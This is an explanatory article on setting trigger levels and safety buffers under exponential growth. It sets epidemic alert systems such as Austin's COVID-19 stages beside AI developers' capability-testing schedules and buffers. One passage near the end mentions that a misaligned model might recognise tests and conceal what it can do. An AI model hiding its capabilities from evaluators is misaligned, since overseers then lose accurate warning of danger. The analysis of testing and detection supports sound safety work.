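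Simulations produce overshoots of a similar size. *Post-Lockdown Abatement of COVID-19 by Fast Periodic Switching* (2020) simulates a rule that starts a lockdown whenever infections cross a threshold. With data two weeks old, the rule led to repeated waves that reached about 20 times the threshold and infected 3 to 5% of the population. By the formula, 20-fold growth in two weeks corresponds to a doubling time of a little over three days.

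Beregi and Parag simulated COVID-19 and Ebola epidemics in which almost every case took 21 days to be reported. Infections peaked at 100 to 1,000 times the target level for COVID-19 but only 4 to 5 times for Ebola. Their assumptions about transmission imply doubling times of roughly 2.9 days for COVID-19 and 10.6 days for Ebola, so the formula gives growth of about 150-fold and 4-fold over 21 days. Waiting for the next policy review can add up to a week, which raises the growth to at most about 770-fold and 6-fold. The simulations also include random transmission and several levels of restrictions, which the formula leaves out, but the ratio of delay to doubling time still accounts for most of the difference between the diseases.

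### When no trigger level gives enough warning

The formula always gives a number, but the number may be useless. The measured quantity may already be above it, or it may be too small to distinguish from noise. Let N be the current value or the lowest value that the measurement can reliably detect, whichever is higher. The longest response time that any trigger level can allow for is then

d × log2(D/N)

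If T is longer than this, moving the trigger cannot help.

Suppose the city can recognise a real rise only once admissions reach 10 a day. Admissions can then double 4.3 times before the hospitals are full, which takes 26 days if they double every six days but only 13 days if they double every three. The city takes 21 days to respond, so it would respond in time only in the slower epidemic.

The other limit can apply in the AI example. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. A developer that started planning with that model, and used the invented threshold of 40 hours, would have had about 360 days before reaching the threshold if the time horizon doubled every 207 days, 228 days if it doubled every 131 days, and 155 days if it doubled every 89 days. Only the slowest rate would have left enough time for a response that takes 274 days.

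Better statistics can lower N only so far. Parag and Donnelly (2022), in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, assumed that every case is reported at once and used the best available method to detect a change in transmission. Detecting a renewed rise after a quiet period still took about one generation time, which is the average interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Detecting a decline was at least 5 to 10 times faster. Rises usually begin when there are few cases and chance has a large effect on the count, whereas declines usually follow restrictions, which tend to begin when there are many cases. Combining data from several regions can make a rise even harder to detect, because falling cases in one region can hide rising cases in another. Parag and Donnelly conclude that new sources of data, such as wastewater, would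 help more than refining the models further, and that acting early may be justified even if it leads to false alarms.

Planners can also act without relying on the measurement. Beregi and Parag tested a fixed cycle of 45 days of lockdown followed by 9 days without restrictions, whatever the case count. For COVID-19, such a cycle could outperform their program once the average reporting delay reached 10.5 to 14 days, although it required more restrictions. The program was still better when delays varied widely between patients, because some reports then arrived early enough to be useful. An AI developer could similarly protect every new model regardless of its test results, which makes sense if the tests cannot give nine months' warning.

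The remaining options change the other terms in the formula. A developer can build most of the safeguards in advance, so that T covers only the time needed to adapt and switch them on. A health authority can slow growth with mild, long-lasting measures. Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, recommend this because mistiming a lockdown does less harm when the epidemic is slower.

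Raising D adds little time, because each doubling of D adds exactly one doubling time, however large D already is. Pellis and colleagues point out that even the immense effort of doubling a region's hospital capacity would have delayed running out of beds by only three days.

### Why the average growth rate gives too small a buffer

Planners who are unsure which of several growth rates is right will underestimate the expected final value if they use the average rate. Growth is exponential, so a rate above the average raises the final value by more than a rate the same distance below the average lowers it.

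In the AI example, the three doubling times give growth factors of 2.5, 4.3 and 8.4 over 274 days. If each doubling time has a probability of one third, the average factor is 5.1. The average growth rate is 0.0079 doublings a day, which gives a factor of only 4.5. A developer that divides 40 hours by 4.5 sets its trigger at 8.9 hours and expects the horizon to be 40 hours when the safeguards are ready, but the average outcome is about 45 hours.

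Averaging the doubling times is worse. Their mean is 142 days, which gives a growth factor of 3.8 and a trigger level of 10.5 hours. With that trigger level, the average outcome is 53 hours. Planners who want an average should therefore calculate the growth factor for each rate and average those factors.

The gap widens with the response time. If T were twice as long, the average factor would be 32, compared with 20 at the average rate. The gap nearly disappears when the rate is known precisely. If the only uncertainty were METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023, it would raise the average factor by only about 1%.

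Even a correct average is a poor guide to safety, because being well below the threshold in one case doesn't undo the harm from being far above it in another. With a growth factor of 5.1, the trigger level is 7.9 hours and the average horizon is exactly 40 hours when the safeguards are ready. That average combines two outcomes below the threshold, at 20 and 34 hours, with one above it, at 67 hours.

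### Choosing a percentile

A developer can instead decide how often it is willing to have its safeguards arrive late. It ranks the possible growth rates from slow to fast and calculates the trigger level from a chosen percentile. At the 90th percentile, there is a 10% chance that growth is faster than planned and the safeguards are late. A developer that uses its central estimate (the 50th percentile) accepts being late half the time, even if that estimate is the best available.

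The next table continues the AI example, using an invented bell curve for the developer's uncertainty about the growth rate. The curve is centred on a doubling time of 131 days, with a 10% chance that the doubling time is shorter than 89 days. The last column shows how early the safeguards are ready if the central estimate is right.

| Percentile of growth rate | Doubling time | Trigger level | Chance of being late | Days early at 131-day doubling |
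|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 131 days | 9.4 hours | 50% | 0 |
| 75th | 105 days | 6.5 hours | 25% | 68 |
| 90th | 89 days | 4.7 hours | 10% | 129 |
| 95th | 82 days | 3.9 hours | 5% | 166 |
| 99th | 71 days | 2.7 hours | 1% | 235 |

Moving from the 50th to the 75th percentile means starting work 68 days earlier and reduces the risk by 25 percentage points. Moving from the 95th to the 99th requires starting earlier by about the same number of days but reduces the risk by only 4 points. The figures for the highest percentiles are also the least reliable, because they depend on the shape of the curve where the developer has no data.

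The percentile is only as reliable as the range of growth rates used to calculate it. The fast end of METR's interval for the trend since 2023 is a doubling time of 107 days. A developer that treated this as the 97.5th percentile would set its trigger at 6.8 hours and believe it was almost certain to be in time. But if the 89-day estimate from the more recent window were right, the horizon would reach 57 hours. METR calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs, so it does not cover the possibility that the trend itself has changed. To include that possibility, the developer has to use its judgement to assign a probability to each time window.

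### Weighing late safeguards against early ones

The right percentile depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If planners assume a doubling time of p and the true doubling time is d, the response is ready T × (d/p − 1) days before the quantity reaches the threshold of concern. A negative result means the response is late. The table applies this formula to the three trigger levels from the AI example and gives the time horizon on the day the safeguards are ready.

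| Trigger level | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 40 hours, on time | 68 hours, 101 days late | 135 hours, 156 days late |
| 9.4 hours | 23 hours, 159 days early | 40 hours, on time | 79 hours, 88 days late |
| 4.7 hours | 12 hours, 363 days early | 20 hours, 129 days early | 40 hours, on time |

A cautious trigger is wasteful if growth turns out to be slow. With the 4.7-hour trigger and 207-day doubling, the developer has its safeguards ready about a year before it needs them. During that year it pays for monitoring, turns away some legitimate users, and uses engineers who could have been working on something else. Regulators have the same problem with compute thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes setting the limit below the computation used for the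 most advanced models as the most cautious choice, but warns that this may burden developers unnecessarily.

A response can be late by at most T but early by any amount. Counting only the days early or late therefore makes caution look worse than it is, because a day above the threshold without safeguards may do far more harm than a day of unneeded safeguards.

Planners can take this into account by choosing the trigger with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the three doubling times are equally likely, an unneeded day of safeguards is a loss of 1 unit, and a day above the threshold without safeguards is a loss of k units. The expected loss is then about 86k for the 16-hour trigger, 53 + 29k for the 9.4-hour trigger and 164 for the 4.7-hour trigger. The 16-hour trigger is best only if k is below about 0.9, which means that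 a day above the threshold without safeguards is less bad than an unneeded day of them. The 4.7-hour trigger is best once k exceeds 3.8. A developer can therefore choose a trigger without knowing k precisely. If it believes that a day above the threshold without safeguards is at least four times as bad as an unneeded day of them, it should plan for the fastest of the three growth rates.

This calculation treats every late day as equally harmful, but a model at 135 hours is probably more dangerous than one at 41, which is a reason to set the trigger even lower.

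Choosing a percentile implies a similar judgement about losses. If losses are proportional to the number of doublings above or below the threshold, rather than days, the 90th percentile minimises expected loss when a doubling above is nine times as bad as a doubling below. The 99th percentile implies a ratio of 99 to 1. Planners who find it hard to justify a percentile may find it easier to discuss the ratio.

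Epidemiologists have included such costs in their models, with very different values. The case study in *Bayesian Epidemic Detection in Multiple Populations* (2015), which concerns when to announce that an epidemic has begun, sets the cost of a false alarm at 20 and the cost of delay at 1. Beregi and Parag assign a cost of 0.15 to each day of full lockdown and 5 to each day on which infections exceed the target by more than half. One day of such overshoot therefore counts as much as 33 days of lockdown, in addition to a smaller cost that rises with the number of infections. They chose these values to study how control works rather than measuring them. For example, they made lockdown 15 times as costly as mild social distancing, although some studies of COVID-19 put the ratio at 5 or 6. A health authority that used the same method would have to defend its own values in public.

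There is better evidence that being late is worse than being early. Morris and colleagues modelled a lockdown that a government can sustain for only four weeks. Starting it at the ideal time cut the peak from about 30% of the population infected at once to under 15%, while starting a week late barely lowered the peak. Starting a week early also did damage, because infections rose again after the lockdown ended, but the second wave was smaller and slower than the peak after a late start. An early start also gave the government time to correct its mistake. The difference between early and late was larger for faster epidemics.

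Acting early can even reduce the total time under restrictions. *Modelling transmission and control of the COVID-19 pandemic in Australia* (2020) compared strong social distancing that began at 1,000 cases with the same measures begun at 2,000 cases, about three days later. The later start doubled the peak, and restrictions had to last an average of 24 days longer to bring cases down, though this varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 11 days). The extra time was needed because infections had doubled in three days but took much longer to halve. Starting three days earlier therefore shortens restrictions overall, provided that the epidemic would have reached the higher trigger anyway.

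AI developers should not expect a similar saving, because their safeguards have to stay for as long as the model is in use.

### Uncertainty about the threshold and the response time

The threshold of concern, D, may also be wrong, and an error in it changes the trigger level in proportion. If the danger begins at 20 hours instead of 40, every trigger level in the AI example should be half as high. With a doubling time of 89 days, that mistake loses 89 days of warning.

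Researchers have tried to base D on evidence. For example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) derives it from expected harm, but finds too little evidence to set a number for biological risks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative even when they are uncertain. It proposes Bayesian networks, which link estimates of separate factors, such as an attacker's skill and a model's test results, through probabilities that researchers can update. A developer could use such a network to assign probabilities to a range of values for D, and combine these with the range of growth rates.

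An error in T has a larger effect when growth is fast. If the safeguards take 50% longer to build than planned, the developer in the example needs another 77 days. In that time, the horizon grows by an extra 29% if it doubles every 207 days, or 82% if it doubles every 89 days. In the faster case, a model that should have been at 40 hours is at 73 hours.

Combining a cautious value for each of the three quantities is simple but gives a lower trigger than planners may intend. Suppose that D has a 95% range of 20 to 80 hours around a central value of 40, that T has a standard deviation of 45 days, that the growth rate follows the bell curve described earlier, and that the errors are independent. These ranges are also invented. If the developer takes the cautious 10% point of each quantity, it uses 25 hours for D, 332 days for T and 89 days for d, which gives a trigger of 1.9 hours. But D, T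 and d are unlikely all to be that unfavourable at once. If the developer instead combines the full range of possible values for all three, it needs a trigger of about 3.9 hours for a 10% chance of being late. Uncertainty about growth alone lowered the trigger from 9.4 to 4.7 hours, so in this example it matters more than uncertainty about D and T combined.

Finally, the developer has to decide when a noisy measurement counts as passing the trigger. On METR's expanded task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The estimate is above the 4.7-hour trigger (284 minutes), but the interval extends well below that trigger and also includes the 9.4-hour one (563 minutes). On the older suite, METR's interval for the same model ran from less than 2 hours to more than 20, which includes all three triggers.

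If the developer acts only when the best estimate reaches the trigger, a measurement that is too low uses up part of the buffer. The upper end of the interval around the 320-minute estimate is 2.3 times the estimate, a difference of about 106 days of growth at 89-day doubling. The developer can guard against this by acting when the upper end of the interval reaches 4.7 hours, which would happen at an estimate of about 2.1 hours if the interval had the same relative width. Better measurement would let the developer wait longer before acting without taking more risk.

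## How often AI developers test and how large a buffer they leave

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a rule for how much a model's effective compute may grow before the next round of tests. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a new model has four times the effective compute of an old one, matching it with the old methods would have taken four times the old model's computation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave their safety buffer as a number, and both later withdrew it.

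### The rules of 2023 and 2024

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every 4x increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It aimed for tests that a model would pass while still a factor of 6 below the threshold of concern. Anthropic needed this buffer because capability rises in steps from one model to the next and because thorough testing takes a long time. Testers usually have to train the model further to bring out its capabilities. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the 4x interval so that training could continue during the tests.

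The compute rule and the calendar rule covered different kinds of growth. Anthropic tracked effective compute through measures such as cross-entropy loss, which was also the basis of OpenAI's later perplexity proposal. The tests every three months were meant to catch gains from later training and better tools, which this measure doesn't capture.

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), OpenAI said it would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It named no buffer and relied on forecasts instead, because some safeguards, such as tighter security, take a long time to put in place. A team would report to the company's leaders every month, and restrictions would apply as soon as the team forecast that a model would reach a dangerous level.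 In one hypothetical scenario, the team discovers a much better way of prompting a model, updates its forecast, and warns that the next model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months.

A forecast can allow for faster growth, which a fixed ratio cannot, but it is least reliable when growth departs from the trend. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, considered this the biggest danger in OpenAI's approach, because the company might fail to anticipate a sudden jump in the most dangerous situations. Testing at every doubling of computation limits how much is added between tests, but a dangerous ability can still appear within a single doubling.

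In May 2024 Google DeepMind said it aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). It would design the tests so that a model passed them before it came within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical capability level. The company roughly estimated that a 6x increase in effective compute corresponds to 2 to 2.5 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training.

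| Rule | Test after growth of | Calendar interval | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | 3 months | 6x |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2x, or a major breakthrough | none (monthly reports) | no figure |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning | 6x, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x | 6 months | no figure |

### Converting the rules into months

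How much time these rules allow depends on how fast effective compute grows. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustrative rate of 9x a year, from 3x more computation and 3x better algorithms. At double that pace, two years of growth would fit into one, so effective compute would grow 81x a year. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, it takes 12 × ln k / ln G months to grow by a factor of k.

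| Growth per year | Months to grow 2x | Months to grow 4x | Months to grow 6x | Months from 4x to 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 2.2 |
| 36x | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| 81x | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 1.1 |

The last column shows how much time Anthropic's 2023 compute rule leaves in the worst case, when a model is just below the trigger level at one test and has grown 4x by the next. The model is then a factor of 1.5 below the threshold of concern, which it reaches in 2.2 months at 9x a year or 1.1 months at 81x. If it instead passes the trigger level halfway between tests, it is a factor of 3 below the threshold at the next test, which leaves six months at 9x a year.

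When the interval between tests equals the buffer, as in Google DeepMind's rule, the worst case leaves no margin, because a model just below the trigger level at one test reaches the critical capability level exactly at the next. If growth is 9x a year and that next test takes a month while training continues, the model is 20% past the critical level when the results arrive. OpenAI's doubling rule with a 6x buffer would have left a 3x margin in the worst case.

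The three-month tests would improve these figures considerably if they covered the newest models and measured the same kind of growth. At 9x a year, effective compute grows 1.7x in three months, so a 6x buffer would leave 6.8 months even in the worst case. The 4x rule would trigger a test before the three-month rule only if effective compute grew more than 256x a year. But both companies described the three-month rule as a check on fine-tuning and similar improvements, and testing existing models reveals little about a much larger one still in training.

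Yearly growth rates describe a series of models and can be misleading when applied to a single training run. While a developer trains one model on a fixed number of chips, total computation grows in proportion to time. As an invented example, suppose a run passes the trigger level on day 10 and the developer tests the model on day 40, at 4x the trigger level. The run reaches 6x on day 60, so the testers have 20 days instead of the 2.2 months in the table. They would also be testing an unfinished model, which may do worse than the final version because it has not yet been fine-tuned.

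Even 2.2 months seems far too short next to the nine-month response time in the earlier AI example, most of which went into building safeguards. Anthropic could manage with less time in 2023 because it had committed to pause if the safeguards were late. A pause stops the growth, so the buffer has to cover only the wait for the test and the test itself. Without a pause, it must also cover the time spent building safeguards. If analysis takes 30 days and the safeguards another 153, as in the earlier example, a developer testing at 4x intervals needs a buffer of about 12x when growth is 9x a year and 36x when it is 81x.

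### Why Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six and removed the 6x figure, but kept the 4x compute rule. In the changelog attached to its current policy, Anthropic gives a separate reason for each change.

The company lengthened the interval because the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. The first year offers some support for this. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. At 9x a year, effective compute grows by less than 2% in three days. Weak elicitation can use up much more of the buffer. If the tests miss abilities worth a factor of 3 in effective compute (an invented figure), a 6x buffer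 shrinks to 2x, and the time it covers at 9x a year falls from 9.8 months to 3.8. Anthropic judged that better elicitation would not have changed the result because its models had been far enough below the thresholds.

Anthropic dropped the 6x figure because it thought the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer should be. To design a test that triggers 6x early, testers need to know how a model at the threshold of concern would score, and how the score would change if the model had a sixth of the effective compute. Nobody had a model at the threshold to test. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would also have needed this knowledge after an alarm, when it had to decide whether the test had been too cautious, meaning that it had created a buffer of more than 6x.

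Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a general obligation to make the case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. To do this, it had to elicit the model's capabilities as strongly as it expected a real attacker to, and informally estimate how much further progress would add. The company argued that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board of directors to approve each one beforehand.

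SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, objected that the new policy was vaguer and amounted to asking the public to trust Anthropic. A company that decides case by case what "sufficiently far" means can relax that standard as its models improve, and competition gives it a motive to do so. The old policy was less precise than this criticism implies, because Anthropic described the five tasks behind one of its main tests as placeholders it expected to replace. But outsiders could check whether the company had tested on schedule, and they learned of the three-day delay because the schedule was fixed.

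Other critics accepted a six-month interval for the time being but noted that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. They also thought the interval would become too long as models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up. In six months, effective compute grows 3x at a yearly rate of 9x, and 9x at a yearly rate of 81x. Growth between six-monthly tests exceeds 6x once the yearly rate exceeds 36x. At that rate the 4x compute rule would trigger a test after 4.6 months, so the danger comes from gains that effective compute does not measure. A developer could avoid the problem by testing every finished model before release, but this delays each launch and creates pressure to rush the tests.

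### What a formal model implies about late detection

The arithmetic so far assumes that a test always detects when a model has passed the trigger level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) drop this assumption in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* and calculate how late imperfect tests are likely to detect it.

Their model places every danger on one scale, from mild to severe, and assumes that researchers can rank tests by the level of danger each can detect. A test for a higher level than the AI system has reached always comes back negative, so tests can miss danger but never exaggerate it. Evaluators take the highest level that any test has detected as their estimate. The last ingredient is the test sensitivity r, which describes how well the tests cover each part of the scale. If the system's true level is y and the trigger level is L, the probability that the tests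 show the trigger has been passed is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from L to y

When the sensitivity is the same everywhere, the probability of detection becomes 1 − e^(−r(y − L)). It is zero when the system reaches the trigger level (y = L) and rises as the system moves past it. On average, the system is 1/r past the trigger level when the tests detect the crossing. Detection is therefore always late, and the estimate of danger is never too high.

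If the scale counts doublings of effective compute and the sensitivity is 1 per doubling (an invented value), then under the numerical rules the tests have a 63% chance of firing by one doubling past the trigger level and a 90% chance by 2.3 doublings, or 4.9x growth. A 6x buffer is 2.6 doublings, so even a developer that tested continuously would have a 7.5% chance of reaching the threshold of concern without an alarm. With half the sensitivity, the chance would be 27%.

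The next table applies the same formula to Anthropic's reason for testing less often. It compares a developer that runs tests of sensitivity 1 every three months with one that tests every six months but uses tests twice as sensitive. Both have a 6x buffer, the system is equally likely to pass the trigger level at any point between two tests, and the only growth is in effective compute. The figures are the chances that the system reaches the threshold of concern before any test fires.

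| Growth per year | Every 3 months, sensitivity 1 | Every 6 months, sensitivity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9x | 12% | 4% |
| 81x | 18% | 34% |

When effective compute grows 9x a year, the slower schedule with better tests is clearly safer. At 81x a year, effective compute grows 9x between six-monthly tests, and better tests can't give warning of a system that passes both the trigger level and the threshold between two of them. The two schedules are equally good at about 28x a year. With these invented sensitivities, Anthropic's argument therefore holds at its own illustrative growth rate but fails if progress is twice as fast (81x a year). The argument also requires that the extra time produce better tests. If the sensitivity stays at 1, moving from three months to six at 9x a year raises the chance of a missed warning from 12% to 18%.

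Gaps in test coverage are worse than low sensitivity throughout. If no test covers a stretch of the scale, r is zero there, and the evaluators' estimate doesn't change while the system advances through the gap. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing effort between tests just above the current frontier, which keep the estimate up to date, and tests for much more severe dangers, which limit how late detection can be. They identify uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and competition between developers as the main obstacles. Either can keep developers from building good tests or acting on the results.

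Putting every danger on one scale is a strong simplification, since a model may be harmless in biology and dangerous in cybersecurity. Sensitivity is also hard to estimate, because developers seldom learn what their tests missed. It may also fall as models become more capable, when it matters most. In 2023 Anthropic expected that a misaligned model at a higher capability level might recognise certain tests and conceal what it can do.

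### The rules in 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, has no compute interval or numerical buffer. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its models as of a date no more than 30 days earlier. Just before a new report appears, the latest one can therefore be about seven months out of date. In that time, effective compute grows 3.6x if the growth rate is 9x a year and 13x if it is 81x a year.

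Off-cycle updates fill part of this gap. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. All of these are deadlines for publication, so Anthropic may well test more often than it reports.

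The change in the pause commitment affects the required buffer more than the reporting schedule does. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors, though it says it would also consider pausing in other cases. If training continues while the company builds safeguards, growth continues too, and the buffer has to be closer to the 12x or 36x calculated above than to the original 6x.

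Google DeepMind dropped its numbers earlier. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. Under the current version 3.1, from April 2026, it carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions of the same model, it first checks general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. It repeats the full assessment only if capabilities have increased enough to undermine its earlier judgement that the risks were acceptable. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) mentions another addition in version 3.1, lower "tracked capability levels" for less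 extreme risks.

Under a release-based schedule, a company that releases models more often also tests more often, but nothing limits how much a model can gain between two assessments. Google DeepMind now describes its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical capability levels, and it can adjust the thresholds if progress speeds up. In 2024, the warning was due at least 6x in effective compute before those levels. A small buffer may be enough against misuse by outsiders, because the company can hold back a model that lacks safeguards, but it gives less protection during internal use.

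European law now adds obligations that the companies cannot rewrite themselves. The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who can show compliance by following a code of practice. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

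Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that evaluation should continue throughout a model's life. Between full assessments, they run quicker, "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points, according to the law firm Kennedys. These trigger points determine when developers test and are separate from the trigger levels at which they respond. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, says the full risk assessment must be complete before the model goes on the market. Combining quick and full assessments partly resolves the conflict Anthropic described between frequent and thorough testing, because developers can track growth closely with the quick tests while experts take longer over the full assessment. This works only if the quick tests are sensitive enough to show when a full assessment can't wait.

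The code also requires a safety margin but does not set its size. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must judge whether the risks are acceptable before continuing with development or release, using risk tiers with built-in safety margins. A developer could use a 2x or a 20x margin if it can defend the choice. Kennedys notes that a developer must be able to show why the risks are acceptable and must notify the EU's AI Office of its framework. Regulators can therefore ask which growth rate and response time a margin assumes, which outsiders often cannot learn from a voluntary policy.

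Signatories reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. At a growth rate of 9x a year, a model just below the trigger level would use up a 6x buffer more than two months before an annual review, so the review cannot replace frequent tests. It can catch a slower problem, in which the developer tests on schedule but faster growth has made the framework's test intervals too long and its margins too small.

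## How epidemic alert stages are set by simulation

AI developers had little evidence for choosing a 6x buffer over any other. Epidemiologists are better able to choose trigger levels because they know roughly how infections spread. They can simulate an epidemic hundreds of times under different trigger levels to see how often hospitals overflow. Austin, Texas, set its COVID-19 alert stages this way in May 2020, for a metropolitan area of about 2.2 million people. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) explains the method and applies it to the situation in October 2020. City officials were on the research team, so the paper is not an independent evaluation.

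### From a transmission model to admission levels

The Austin model divides the population into ten groups by age and medical risk. Each day it moves some people in each group between states, for example from susceptible to infected, or from a general ward to intensive care. The modellers fitted it to local hospital data from February to October 2020, which covered a stay-home order, a reopening, a summer surge and a second round of restrictions. They compared these periods to estimate how much each alert stage reduces transmission.

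| Stage | Example measures | Reduction in transmission | Reproduction number | Daily admissions at which it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Masks and distancing recommended | 51.3% | 2.29 | – |
| Yellow | Mask mandate, some limits on bars and indoor dining | 60.3% | 1.87 | 10 |
| Orange | Mask mandate, no indoor dining | 69.2% | 1.45 | 20 |
| Red | Shelter-in-place order | 78.2% | 1.02 | 120 |

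The last column gives the admission levels found by simulation, as seven-day averages. The reproduction numbers assume that nobody is immune. Under that assumption, even the red stage would only keep infections steady, so the plan relies on some immunity to bring them down. If a tenth of the population were immune, the red stage's reproduction number would be about 0.92.

The threshold of concern was 331 intensive-care patients, the number Austin's hospitals said they could treat. They had 1,500 beds for COVID-19 patients in all, but about 30% of those patients needed intensive care, so the intensive-care beds would fill first, when around 1,100 COVID-19 patients were in hospital.

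To test a set of admission levels, the modellers simulated the following year 300 times. The runs differ because infection depends partly on chance and the program draws some properties of the disease at random. In every run, the city moves to a stricter stage when average admissions rise above that stage's level, moves back when they fall below it, and stays in each stage for at least two weeks.

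The program then gives each day a penalty based on its stage. A day in blue has a penalty of 1 unit, and the penalty is ten times higher at each stricter stage, reaching 1,000 for a day in red. The program picks the set of levels with the lowest average penalty among those that keep intensive care within capacity in at least 95% of runs. Because levels tuned to one set of runs may do worse on another, Yang and colleagues tested the result on 300 new runs. Intensive care exceeded capacity in 2.7% of them.

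Red starts at six times the orange level, whereas orange starts at only twice the yellow level. This is partly because one day in red costs as much as ten in orange, so it is worth entering orange early to slow the epidemic. Slower growth requires a smaller safety buffer, which lets the city wait longer before it enters red. When the modellers allowed only yellow and red, red had to start at 90 admissions instead of 120, and the median time in red rose from 14 days to 65. The general formula for a trigger level cannot account for this effect, because it assumes that growth stays the same until the response works.

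### How other rules performed in Austin

Yang and colleagues ran the same simulated year under several other rules, including one from France and a widely cited reopening indicator from the Harvard Global Health Institute.

| Rule | Red stage starts at | Median days in red | Runs over intensive-care capacity | Median peak of intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, four stages | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% | 255 |
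| Two stages | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% | 268 |
| Four stages, set to protect total beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% | 275 |
| French rule | 60% of intensive-care beds occupied | 39 | 38% | 312 |
| Harvard indicator | 25 reported cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% | 122 |

The French rule triggered restrictions late, at 60% of intensive-care capacity, which leaves room for occupancy to grow 1.67x, or about three quarters of a doubling. *Modeling robust COVID-19 intensive care unit occupancy thresholds for imposing mitigation*, which simulates Chicago, finds that in a growing epidemic the number of intensive-care patients keeps rising for about two weeks after restrictions begin. The buffer lasts that long only if the number doubles no faster than every 19 days. Starting late did not reduce time in red either, since the simulated city spent nearly three times as long there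 under the French rule as under its own plan. The Chicago study concludes that intensive-care occupancy can still serve as a trigger if the level is low, the authorities act promptly, and the restrictions push the reproduction number below 1, but that stricter measures could not make up for a delay.

The real French rule also required more than 250 infections a week per 100,000 people, so including this condition could only have made the rule trigger later. But the simulation tested the rule in Austin and gives little information about how France fared. *Modelling intensive care unit capacity under different epidemiological scenarios* points out that governments did not impose restrictions at an exact trigger. In autumn 2020, France locked down earlier than it would have under the highest trigger in that study.

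The Harvard indicator was too strict by Austin's standard. In the median run, the city spent six weeks in red even though more than 200 intensive-care beds were still free at the peak. The indicator is based on cases per person and doesn't account for how many beds a city has. It also depends on the share of infections that testing finds. The simulation assumed that one infection in ten is reported. If two in ten were reported, red would start at half as many infections.

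However, Austin's standard counts only the costs of restrictions, so an infection matters only if it helps to fill the hospitals. Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, simulated an earlier version of the plan with a single lockdown stage. The triggers they recommended kept hospitals within capacity but led to 2,929 expected deaths by September 2021. With no further lockdown, they projected 2,957 deaths, not counting those caused by full hospitals. A city that also wanted to prevent infections would choose lower trigger levels, closer to the Harvard ones.

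### The winter of 2020 and the Delta variant

In October 2020 Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The modellers reran the search and advised the city to lower the orange and red trigger levels. City leaders feared that a sudden change would undermine public trust, so they waited until admissions were rising to announce it, but left enough time to prepare people.

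Austin entered the red stage on 23 December. Intensive care peaked 20 days later at just below 200 patients, so the plan worked, but with almost no margin. The red stage lasted 48 days, whereas the October simulation had given a 90% range of 0 to 16 days. It lasted longer partly because the lower trigger levels made the city enter red sooner and leave it later.

By March 2021, COVID-19 had killed 73 of every 100,000 residents of Austin's main county, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. The lower death rate is weak evidence that the plan worked, because counties also differ in age, income and willingness to follow restrictions.

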